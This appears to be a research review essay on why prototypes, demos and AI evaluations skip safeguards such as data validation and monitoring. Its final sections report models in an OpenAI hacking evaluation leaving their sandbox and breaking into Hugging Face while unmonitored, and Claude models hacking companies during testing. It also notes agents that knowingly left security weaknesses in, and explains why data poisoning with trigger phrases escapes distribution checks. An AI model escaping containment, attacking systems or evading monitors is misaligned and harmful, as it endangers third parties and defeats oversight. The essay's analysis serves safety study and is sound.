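Teams that plan to continue mostly plan to add features. In the sample that Nolte and colleagues studied, 54% of teams described concrete plans. Of these, 73% wanted to add something new and 12% wanted to finish what they had set out to build. Winning a prize at an event with very few prizes multiplied the odds of further work in the first week by about six, but the effect was brief. Work that lasted for months was associated instead with a range of skills in the team, a good match between those skills and the technology, and plans to find users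 or funding. Projects with intense activity in the first week were less likely to last. Teams whose members already know the technology are probably also better placed to replace stubs with working code, but on average, members listed only a quarter of their project's technologies as skills.

In a follow-up of five teams in the 2019 workshop, other groups took over some projects without the original members. Copying individual files is much more common. Imam and colleagues identified 581,579 code files that team members had created during hackathons and found exact copies of 28.8% of them in other projects. Almost 60% of the hackathon projects had none of their code reused. More than half of the copied files went only to small projects, and fewer than a tenth reached projects the researchers call large, which could have as few as seven developers.

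*One-off Events?* (Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, added surveys of 298 hackathon participants and 118 developers who had reused hackathon code. The participants were generally satisfied with their projects but unlikely to continue them. Most had done little to encourage reuse and didn't know whether anyone had copied their code. The developers who had reused code mostly found it easy to use. Fewer than 3% of the people approached gave usable answers, so the results may not be typical. Still, participants who don't know about a copy can't warn its new owner that the login is a stub. This resembles the problem of undeclared consumers, except that here developers have copied the code itself.

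It is unknown how often the copied files contain such stubs. Halmans and colleagues did not check whether any of the code in their collection worked, and they list the quality of hackathon code as a question for future research.

The ethnographer Lilly Irani offers a different explanation of why safeguards get little attention at hackathons. *Hackathons and the Making of Entrepreneurial Citizenship* (Irani, 2015) uses a hackathon in India to argue that these events always shape the people who attend, even when they produce no technology. Participants learn to value quick action with people like themselves over the slow work of building agreement across social differences. *Hackathon*, a related essay about Delhi in 2012, describes hackathons as planning by "trial-and-demo", in which each trial tests whether anyone will give a project labour, money or partnership. On this view, a prototype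 succeeds once it attracts a backer, whether or not it works. The people it might harm are often absent, and finding out what they need takes longer than a weekend. An ethnography can't show how common this is, but it helps explain why a team might leave out a safeguard without feeling that it had made a trade-off.

### Applications built with AI coding tools

Turning a hackathon prototype into a product used to require an engineer, who had to make it work for real users and might notice the stubs. People can now skip that step through vibe coding, in which someone describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it with little human review. That person can then put the application online without being able to read its code.

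Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications that the AI tools Claude Code and Lovable had written almost entirely. For half of them, the first and last changes were at most about eight days apart. About 11% were online. The researchers chose 200 of the online web applications at random, had AI agents search them for weaknesses, and confirmed each weakness by hand. They found 1,186 weaknesses, with at least one in 182 of the 200 applications, and rated about two thirds of them high or critical in severity.

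They also examined how each weakness arose and attributed 174 of them (14.7%) to what they call demo-oriented design. One application stored its users' login tokens in an encoding that anyone can reverse, with a comment explaining that this was for a demo. Another 50 (4.2%) came from tasks that someone had marked for later and never done. In one case, the sign-in code did not check passwords. In place of the check, it had a comment with a reminder to add one, followed by "For now, just log them in".

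Together, these two causes account for 19% of the weaknesses. More than half (658) came from security rules that the user's request had not mentioned, such as checking on the server that a person is allowed to see a record. A demo wouldn't reveal that such a rule was missing, but it didn't necessarily cause the omission, since someone who has never heard of the rule will leave it out even without a deadline. The division between causes is rough because it depends partly on comments in the code. If an agent took a shortcut for a demo without saying so, the resulting weakness might have been counted under another cause.

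An experiment in the same study comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers took 70 of the weaknesses, restored each application to its state just before the weakness appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They varied one condition at a time and ran each version three times. In the standard version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra received a short request like one a non-expert might write.

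| Version | Runs in which the weakness returned |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
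| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |

Saying that the code was for production more than halved the rate, which fell from 31.0% to 11.9% for the weaknesses that came from demo-oriented design. The same model could therefore write safer code, but often didn't until someone told it that the code was for real use. In about a fifth of the runs in which a weakness returned, the agent recognised the risk but left the weakness in. The researchers didn't test a request that mentioned a demo, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning one would be worse than saying nothing. It does suggest that someone who asks for a quick prototype and then puts it online will get a less secure application than if they had said at the start that it was for production.

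The detailed technical request probably did badly because the agent followed it exactly and used less of its own judgment about security. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to specify software carefully, although a specification that included the security rules might well have done better.

The audit had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show that AI made the audited applications less secure. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports a much smaller check, which scanned seven early products and found weaknesses in several, but it had no comparison group either. Inexperienced people were putting insecure websites online long before AI could help them, though presumably fewer of them built a working application with a customer database.

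The best evidence on maintenance comes from established projects. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 changes that five AI coding assistants had made to 6,299 popular open-source projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem, and 89% of the problems were code smells, which make a program harder to maintain without breaking it. Overall, the AI changes removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

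Developers fixed some of the problems quickly. Maintainers of ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, replaced code by Claude that hid errors within hours of finding it. Another project took 42 days to fix a mistake that crashed part of its program. When the researchers looked, 22.7% of the problems were still there. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers were steadily working through the backlog, a smaller share of the oldest problems should remain. They seem to fix most problems early and leave the rest, although the older problems also came from earlier AI tools and a different mix of projects.

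These projects had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and most probably had someone maintaining them. If an owner builds an application in a week and then leaves it alone, nobody is there to fix anything even in the first few months.

### When it pays to fix things later

Most prototypes never become products, so a team that gives every one a full set of safeguards will waste most of that effort. In the parcel example, the check takes four hours to write, and skipping it leads to a loss of 84 hours if the prototype stays in use and the weights then go wrong. Suppose the weights have a 30% chance of going wrong in a prototype that stays in use. If the prototype has a 7% chance of surviving, the six-month survival rate of the student hackathon projects, the average loss from skipping the check is 1.8 hours (0.07 × 0.3 × 84). That is less than the four hours needed to write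 the check, so the team is right to skip it.

The check is worth writing once the chance that the prototype stays in use passes about 16%. When the company decides to keep the prototype, the expected time lost by leaving the check out rises to 25 hours. The same shortcut can therefore be sensible on the day of the demo and wasteful a week later, with no change to the code. A team that takes such shortcuts needs to reconsider them when someone decides to keep the prototype, but that decision can be hard to spot. A manager may ask for the demo to stay up until the end of the month, and then a colleague connects the rota to it.

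Releasing early can also make sense for a finished product. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled a company that can either remove bugs before release or release earlier and patch them afterwards. A software company writes a patch once and can send it to all its customers for almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that recalls a faulty model has to repair every car. The more customers the software company has, the more it gains by releasing early, while the cost of writing the patch stays the same.

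Suppose that releasing a month early earns a company $2 per customer, but it has to lower its price by $1 to cover what bugs cost each customer that month. Fixing the bugs after release costs $50,000 more than fixing them before. Compared with waiting, releasing early loses $40,000 with 10,000 customers, breaks even with 50,000, and gains $50,000 with 100,000. If the company made cars and had to spend an extra $3 repairing each one, releasing early would lose money no matter how many it sold.

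Arora and colleagues also found that a monopolist would release its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One explanation is that the seller ignores the part of the benefit from an earlier release that goes to customers. Holding a product back until it has every safeguard can therefore do harm too. For example, a fraud detector that catches most fraud today may protect more people than a better one released next year.

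But the company can patch only the faults it finds out about, and if it has put off monitoring, it may not find out for a long time. It also has to write the patch when the next demo is already scheduled. The calculation also changes if the harm falls on people who never chose the software, because the company doesn't have to lower its price to account for their losses. And a patch can't undo some kinds of harm. One of the applications that Deng, Fan and Meng examined belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large volume of customer information. Correcting the access rules would protect those records from later visitors, but it couldn't undo any copying that had already happened.

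## Data validation: what it catches and why it is put off

A data fault is easiest to correct before other systems have used the results, so a team needs to notice it within hours or days. Data validation checks for such faults automatically. It guards against one form of technical debt that Sculley and colleagues described at Google, in which a model depends on data that another team may change without warning.

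### How a validation system works

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built because errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy. The system starts with a schema, which describes what each field in the data should contain. It drafts the schema from a first batch of data, and an engineer corrects the draft. For the parcel company in the earlier example, the schema might require every record to have a weight between 0 and 30 kilograms and a service that is either "standard" or "express".

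When new data arrives, the system checks it against the schema. It flags a batch if the weights are missing or if one is 2,000 kilograms. The schema can also allow gaps, for example by requiring a phone number in at least 80% of records.

A batch can pass these checks and still differ a lot from the data the model learned from, so the system also compares live data with training data, and each batch with the one before it. If the difference is too large, it alerts an engineer, who can hold back a new version of the model while looking for the cause. The engineer then corrects either the data or the schema. If a depot has started sending weights in grams, someone has to convert them, but if the company has introduced a same-day service, the data is right and the schema needs a new value.

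One Google team used machine learning to collect customer feedback inside apps. Validation showed that one text field was in lower case in the live data but had capitals inside words in the training data, so the model was receiving values that were not in its training data. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved. A model with this fault still makes predictions, so a demo might look normal.

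To compare two sets of data, the system needs a measure of how far apart they are. Google's uses the largest change in the share of any single value:

d(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the training data with value i, and qᵢ is the share of the live data with that value. Suppose the scales break at some of the parcel company's depots, and the software there records every parcel as weighing 1 kilogram. That weight is plausible, so it passes the range check. Whether the comparison catches the fault depends on how many parcels go through those depots.

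| Recorded weight | Training data | Live data, half of parcels affected | Live data, 8% of parcels affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 kg | 40% | 70% | 44.8% |
| 2–5 kg | 30% | 15% | 27.6% |
| 5–10 kg | 20% | 10% | 18.4% |
| Over 10 kg | 10% | 5% | 9.2% |
| Largest change | | 30 points | 4.8 points |

If the system alerts someone when a share changes by 10 percentage points, it will detect the fault when half the parcels are affected but not when 8% are. A fault in a fraction f of the records can't change any share by more than f, so a 10-point threshold will miss every fault that affects fewer than one record in ten.

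Lowering the threshold causes false alarms. In a daily batch of 1,000 parcels, chance alone would move the share of parcels under 2 kg by more than one percentage point on about half of all days. Comparing each depot with its own past works better, because at a depot with broken scales the share of light parcels jumps from 40% to 100%. But someone has to think of splitting the data by depot and then maintain the extra comparisons.

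A team can write a schema on its first day, but it can't compare training data with live data until it has some live data, so that comparison can reasonably wait until a pilot or launch.

### The data cascades study

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happens when teams neglect their data. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. More than half were at startups. All 53 worked on systems whose mistakes could hurt people, such as tools for diagnosing cancer, approving loans or detecting landslides.

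The researchers use "data cascade" to mean a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes damage later in a project and leaves technical debt. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

In one example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, which helped the models score well. The models would also have done well in a demo using clean images, but in real use, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make them miss the disease. Problems caused by differences between the physical world and the training data took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after launch.

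| Cause of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world changes or is messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Developers know too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching from data that lacks most of the attacks |
| Developers and data collectors have conflicting rewards | 32.1% | A GPS app left on the wrong setting records positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
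| Organisations document data poorly | 20.8% | A medical robotics team loses four months of data |

Data validation would have caught only some of these faults. A simple check on the time between records would have exposed the GPS setting on the first day, and comparing new images with earlier ones might well have revealed that the camera had moved. A dusty image would pass a schema check because it has the right format and size, although a team that had thought to measure sharpness could have flagged it. No automatic check would have alerted the wildlife team to attacks that nobody had entered. The team found out because patrollers disputed the model's predictions.

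Sambasivan and colleagues largely blame incentives. Practitioners told them that work on models brought publications, jobs and prestige, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward. Many did their data work under pressure from deadlines and thin margins. Clients were reluctant to pay for good data but expected "magic" from AI, and some practitioners responded by "hacking" a model's performance for demonstrations. The researchers also found that cascades in subjects the developers didn't understand were caused partly by the rush to a proof of concept, an early version that shows an idea can work. Teams mostly consulted subject experts only after a model's results had disappointed them.

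The people who collected the data often had even less reason to be careful. A community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the records, and eventually lost the motivation to keep good ones. Paying for data could also make it worse. Some field workers paid per task invented entries, and high payments sometimes led collectors to record too many cases of one kind. The multitask model predicts a similar result when an employer pays for quantity and can't see quality.

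The 92% figure is the share of people who had met at least one cascade, not the share of projects that had one. If 40% of projects had a cascade, someone who had worked on five would have a 92% chance of having met at least one. The researchers also sought out people working in risky fields, partly through their own contacts, and relied on their accounts. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching anyone work.

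The study's explanation is less certain than its examples. It had no comparison group of teams that rewarded data work, so it can't show that such teams had fewer cascades. Its evidence that cascades are often avoidable comes from a few practitioners who took precautions, such as a marine research team whose field notes were so thorough that a recorded lunch break later helped save a large dataset.

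Differences between regions also suggest that money and existing data matter. Conflicting rewards had led to cascades for 8 of the 14 practitioners in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. The Americans could mostly start from existing data, while most of the others had to collect their own, often by giving nurses or farmers extra work. Sambasivan and colleagues don't count how many practitioners mentioned demos, so demos may be a minor cause.

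### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Only five of the 53 practitioners worked mainly on language technology, and the interviews took place before today's large models existed. More recent studies report many of the same complaints. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people in the European Union between April and December 2025, most of them data specialists and the rest compliance staff. Participants described data quality work as largely invisible and unrewarded, and said it usually got attention only after an audit or a failure. One engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only when something went wrong. Another participant wanted to fix a model that worked badly for some groups of people, but "the business still wants the model live".

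Wang, Groth and colleagues also asked what participants would do with a promising dataset of unclear origin. Several said they would resist pressure from managers and not use it until someone had confirmed that doing so was legal. One said the team might experiment with it anyway to see whether it helped. A data check can therefore withstand pressure to deliver, but in these accounts that depends on the people involved.

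*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 practitioners in the European Union, in which 66% filled in missing values but only 50% verified that data was accurate. Some of the other half may have colleagues who check accuracy. Asked why they dealt with data problems, 68% cited the effect on the model's performance. The tool feature they most wanted was automated data validation, chosen by 69 people, so some teams may not have it because they lack a usable tool.

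Teams that take data seriously still miss faults. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them in the car industry and other safety-critical work. They found that defects spread even in organisations with mature practices, because each team checked its own stage and nobody was responsible for the whole chain. One participant described a dataset of 10,000 crashes that lacked the most severe ones, because those crashes destroy the equipment that records them. The missing 10% accounted for 95% of the fatal accidents. Comparing training data with live data wouldn't reveal this, since the same crashes are missing from both.

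The volume of data also makes some checks circular. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that nobody could inspect every label in the team's road images, so the team trained a model on them and rechecked the images where its prediction was furthest from the label. This finds far more mistakes than people could find by hand. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so if the labelers consistently made a mistake, the model will have learned it too.

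Many developers now build on models pre-trained by another organisation. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 such developers, surveyed 86 and classified 874 reported AI incidents. They concluded that developers were well aware of safety problems but often did too little about them at the start of a project, when choosing a model and learning what data had gone into it. Only 3 of the 18 interviewees described examining the contents of a dataset at that stage, and 5 described looking up information about the model.

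The survey seems to contradict the finding that early data checks are inadequate. Developers rated "ensure dataset quality" 3.25 on a scale from 1 (never done) to 4 (a critical priority), the highest score of any practice. Collecting user feedback scored lowest, at 2.86. But the survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which left out the early checks. The finding about them therefore rests on what 18 people brought up in interviews of about an hour. Ensuring dataset quality mostly meant improving the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Better fine-tuning data can make a product safer, and can also make the product work better in front of a customer.

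Gao and colleagues also found a more ordinary explanation, which is that developers lack people, time and money. Developers rated a shortage of people 4.26 out of 5 as an obstacle, tied with poor documentation for the highest rating, and a shortage of time and money 4.00. It is unclear from the incident reports how much harm results. Gao and colleagues linked only 66 of the 874 incidents to fine-tuning data and 4 to the data used to train the original model, but members of the public see only what a system does and may mistake a data fault for an unreliable model.

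### Data work at large AI developers

Large AI developers do pay for data work. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, they outsource much of the work of producing data and training tasks, and Scale AI, historically one of their largest contractors, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. The Information describes fast-growing suppliers that hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering to produce training data, and that build copies of programs such as Excel for models to practise on. OpenAI has a central team to manage these suppliers.

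Spending on expert data fits the multitask model if data counts as part of the measured task. Expert data raises an AI model's scores, which developers report in launch announcements. A check that serves only safety doesn't change those scores, so spending on expert data is weak evidence about whether developers also pay for such checks.

Some data filtering serves both safety and performance. Developers remove duplicates and junk from their training data partly to get a better model from the same amount of computing. That motive could weaken if *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* is right that a model with enough computing power can learn more from raw web pages than from a filtered selection.

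However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that this could take as many as 10³⁰ calculations, far more than any known training run, so for now developers still have a commercial reason to filter for quality.

Filtering data for safety alone can take little computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, which cleared more than 90% of documents with almost no computing. A small language model then judged the rest, using about 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

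The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so a developer would need other safeguards too.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, calls the compute required the main limitation of filtering data and training for safety. This can be true even though a filter adds little to the compute needed to train a new model, because adding one to a finished model means training it again. A developer that puts off the filter until after launch may therefore spend 100% of the original training compute on adding it, instead of 1%.

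Some developers filter for specific dangers, and the survey cites OpenAI's work. Others have put this off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content before training, but leaves detection of specific harms to future work. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most language models get only simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful content. But the works it cites for this claim date from 2020, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

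A filter's effect also needs to be checked again after further training. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering out unsafe pictures reduced quality almost not at all. But when the researchers trained the models further on attractive, entirely safe pictures, every model produced more unsafe images than before. A team polishing a model's output for a launch could undo some of the filter's benefit this way, and would find out only by repeating the safety measurements.

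As with privacy, the law gives companies a reason to track provenance, the record of where data came from and who may use it, even though no audience sees that work. One participant who worked on large general-purpose models told Gopinath and colleagues that the organisation admitted only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, and described how hard it was to know which data was legal at that scale. But a lawyer checking a licence looks for different problems from a safety team, and a properly licensed document can still contain dangerous instructions.

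Poisoning is harder to detect. An attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model will later misbehave, perhaps only when its input contains a particular phrase. A thousand planted documents among 100 million can't change the share of any value by more than 0.001 percentage points, so a comparison like Google's can't detect them. A developer would need tools built to find poisoned data, which wouldn't improve the model's scores. The public figures on data spending don't show how much, if any, goes on such tools. Application developers are poorly placed to do this checking themselves, and 8 of the 18 whom Gao and colleagues interviewed said they relied on the companies that supply models to follow safe practices.

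## Monitoring: what it catches and where it was missing

Data validation checks a model's inputs, while monitoring also measures its outputs and, where possible, their consequences. Monitoring can reveal faults that no check on the data would find, such as a mistake in the program that turns a prediction into a delivery promise. But for this to work, someone has to measure the right thing, notice when it changes and have the authority to act.

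### From a log entry to a halt

Suppose the parcel company from the earlier examples monitors its model. The system logs each parcel's weight, predicted delivery date and actual delivery date. Every night a program uses these logs to compute measures such as the share of parcels that arrived late. If a measure exceeds its threshold, such as 8% for late parcels, the program pages the engineer on call. The engineer looks for the cause and can then correct it, go back to an older model or switch the predictions off. A failure at any of these steps can leave customers with wrong delivery dates.

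Logs often lack something the engineer will need. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes seven focus groups in which 37 practitioners, mostly from banking, finance and online retail, discussed real incidents. People in six of the groups tracked statistics on the model's predictions, but people in only four tracked results such as sales. Only one group recorded which version of its decision rules was in use. If the parcel company began promising delivery a day earlier than the model predicted and didn't log the change, the engineer might spend days examining a model that was working correctly. Logs can also be scattered across many machines, an obstacle listed in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

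The most useful measure of a model is whether its predictions were right, but teams often find out too late. The parcel company learns within days, while a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. Sometimes the system's own action prevents anyone from finding out. A bank that blocks a payment its model flags as fraudulent may never learn that the payment was legitimate. Three of the groups that Leest and colleagues ran had this kind of problem. Teams therefore rely on substitutes, such as the average predicted delivery time, which can change for harmless reasons like a busy week before Christmas.

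Teams can also choose measures because they look good. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems. The interviews predate today's AI agents, since a first version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. One engineer criticised teams that run experiments to "show off these nice precision-recall curves to our bosses". Such curves summarise a model's accuracy on test data and would suit a demo. The engineer thought teams should instead report the business results that everyone else in the company has to answer for.

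As with data validation, a threshold that catches more faults also causes more false alarms. Suppose the parcel company tracks 50 measures whose daily values each follow a bell curve, and a fault shifts one of them by three standard deviations, or three times the typical daily variation.

| How often chance alone crosses each threshold | False alarms in 30 days | Fault caught on the first day | Fault caught within three days |
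|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of days | 75 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 1% of days | 15 | 66% | 96% |
| 0.1% of days | 1.5 | 39% | 77% |

With a 1% threshold and one real fault a month, the engineer gets about 15 false alarms for every fault. A 0.1% threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but will probably miss the fault on its first day. The best choice depends on how much harm a day's delay would do, and few teams know that in advance. An engineer told Shankar and colleagues that the infrastructure for alerts was easy to build, but that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the thresholds. Five of the 18 interviewees also had trouble after colleagues left, because nobody else could interpret the thresholds those colleagues had chosen. Thresholds were still a common complaint in a more recent survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring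 Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025).

People who get many false alarms stop responding to them. One engineer in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years that had meant getting up at night. At another company, new engineers found their first two on-call shifts so alarming that they now shadow a colleague until they know the usual patterns. That company was working on a model to hide the kinds of alert that engineers rarely act on. This should reduce false alarms, but if engineers have been wrongly ignoring one kind of alert, the model will learn to hide it.

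Five of the 18 engineers kept an older or simpler model ready, so that when they decided an alert was real, they could replace the faulty model without stopping the service. Others added a rule to cover the fault, because retraining took too long. For example, when a model failed to recognise the various spellings of the name of Egypt's president, an engineer wrote a rule for that name. These quick repairs can also become technical debt, because the rules pile up, and one engineer considered them too risky to remove even after the model improved.

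Without a fallback, stopping the model stops the service. At the parcel company, that might remove delivery dates from the website, and an engineer on call at night may not want to do it without a manager's approval. A participant in one of the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Why many systems go unmonitored

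*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) estimated from a survey of practitioners that fewer than 40% of models in production had any monitoring. About a third of respondents put the monitored share in their own projects below 20%, while about a fifth put it above 80%. The figures are rough because respondents chose from broad ranges, and they may be out of date.

Practitioners give mostly practical reasons for not monitoring their systems. In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), the most common problems were having to build their own tools, choosing what to measure and lacking experience. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 70% of respondents had seen problems in deployed systems, such as declining accuracy or slow responses, so most had a reason to want monitoring. They also said it was complicated to set up, added to their workload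 and used a lot of storage. Teams would face all of these difficulties even without a demo to prepare.

Rao and colleagues provide more support for the incentive argument. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained of a "move fast and break things" mindset, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. One said developers need customers to ask for monitoring, because otherwise customers have no reason to pay for it.

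But incentives were only one of five groups of obstacles that applied to every kind of monitoring, along with a lack of trusted methods, poor access to information about models, the speed of change, and a shortage of money and qualified staff. Some complaints about incentives had nothing to do with haste. One participant, for example, described waiting months for approval to study how people use a system. The report doesn't give the number of participants who raised each problem, so readers can't tell from it which matters most.

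Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market in commercial and free monitoring products, which offers one way to separate these explanations. If teams mainly lack tools, the share of systems with monitoring should rise as the products improve. If it stays low, weak incentives become a more likely cause.

### A decline that users noticed first

A company can test its product extensively and still miss a drop in quality. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, the last of which the company reversed on 20 April.

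The first change, on 4 March, reduced how much the assistant reasoned by default, because long waits had made the screen appear frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that this would slightly lower the assistant's intelligence and make waits much shorter. The company explained the change to users, but they preferred the old setting, and it restored that on 7 April.

The second, on 26 March, was a bug in a change Anthropic made so that sessions idle for over an hour would be cheaper to resume. The program was supposed to clear the assistant's earlier reasoning from the session once, but it did so again at every later step, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It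 fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for the assistant to keep its messages short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any loss. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction.

Anthropic made all three changes to improve something users notice at once, such as waiting time or wordiness. Each change also made the assistant's work worse, which takes longer to notice. This resembles the shift the multitask model predicts, although Anthropic did try to measure quality. Its evaluations and its staff's own use didn't reproduce the problems at first.

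A bug like the second one can be hard to see in an average, as the broken scales at a few depots were. Suppose the assistant normally succeeds in 70% of sessions, and the bug lowers this to 40% in the 5% of sessions resumed after a long break. Overall success falls only to 68.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 15,000 sessions from before the change and as many from after it. If it looked only at resumed sessions, it would need about 40 from each period. Claude Code probably has enough users for either comparison, but the company can't necessarily tell from a log whether a session succeeded, and nobody would analyze resumed sessions separately without suspecting a problem in them. A demo wouldn't have revealed the bug either, since presenters rarely leave a session idle for an hour.

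Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent in reports and specific examples. This kind of monitoring works only while people are watching the assistant. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who pointed out that when software runs the assistant automatically, a loss of quality can be "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the assistant's standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

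### The evaluations that OpenAI did not monitor

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them left the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). By then Hugging Face had discovered and announced it.

OpenAI already had monitors that could probably have caught this sooner. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and look for signs of dangerous behavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors ran on many of the company's most advanced training runs and on a large majority of its staff's use of AI coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company later analysed the records and concluded that its current monitoring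 system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favorable to the monitors OpenAI had in July, because it applies to the system running in August, after the company had expanded it. For its investigation, OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior. A page helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already seen several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident.

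| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent breaking its restrictions | Leaders handling the July alert are unaware of how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious activity | Staff trace it to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service | Staff repair the service, and the evaluations resume on 7 July |
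| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity | About five and a half hours later, staff begin stopping the evaluations |

The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the first two warnings. In June, the security tool detected real misconduct and the staff on call correctly identified its source, but they wrongly judged that the evaluation didn't need to stop. This may have seemed reasonable at the time, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious-looking activity. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

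### Visible products or deliberate testing?

The gap in coverage fits the argument that companies protect what an audience can see. OpenAI's public products had safeguards that the evaluations lacked, including filters for dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Customers and journalists see when a public product fails, but few people outside the company would normally hear about an evaluation.

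But a company that cared only about preventing harm might also start with its public products, because far more people use them. OpenAI had also invested heavily in monitoring its own coding agents, which no customer sees. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where advanced models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment used for the evaluations and expected it to hold. On this account, the company misjudged where the danger lay, though it gave this explanation itself, after the event.

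OpenAI had also lowered some safeguards on purpose, for safety testing rather than to impress an audience. The company has to know how well a model can hack to decide what protections the model needs before release, and it can't measure this if the model refuses. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar disclosure from Anthropic, which said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Two competitors tested their models this way, which suggests the cause was a common testing practice more than either company's launch schedule.

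The filters were off because the test was meant to measure the model's full ability, and a filter that blocks hacking changes the result of a hacking test. That doesn't fully explain why nobody was monitoring the chain of thought. A monitor that only reads and sends alerts can leave the result unchanged, unless the model behaves differently because it suspects that someone is watching.

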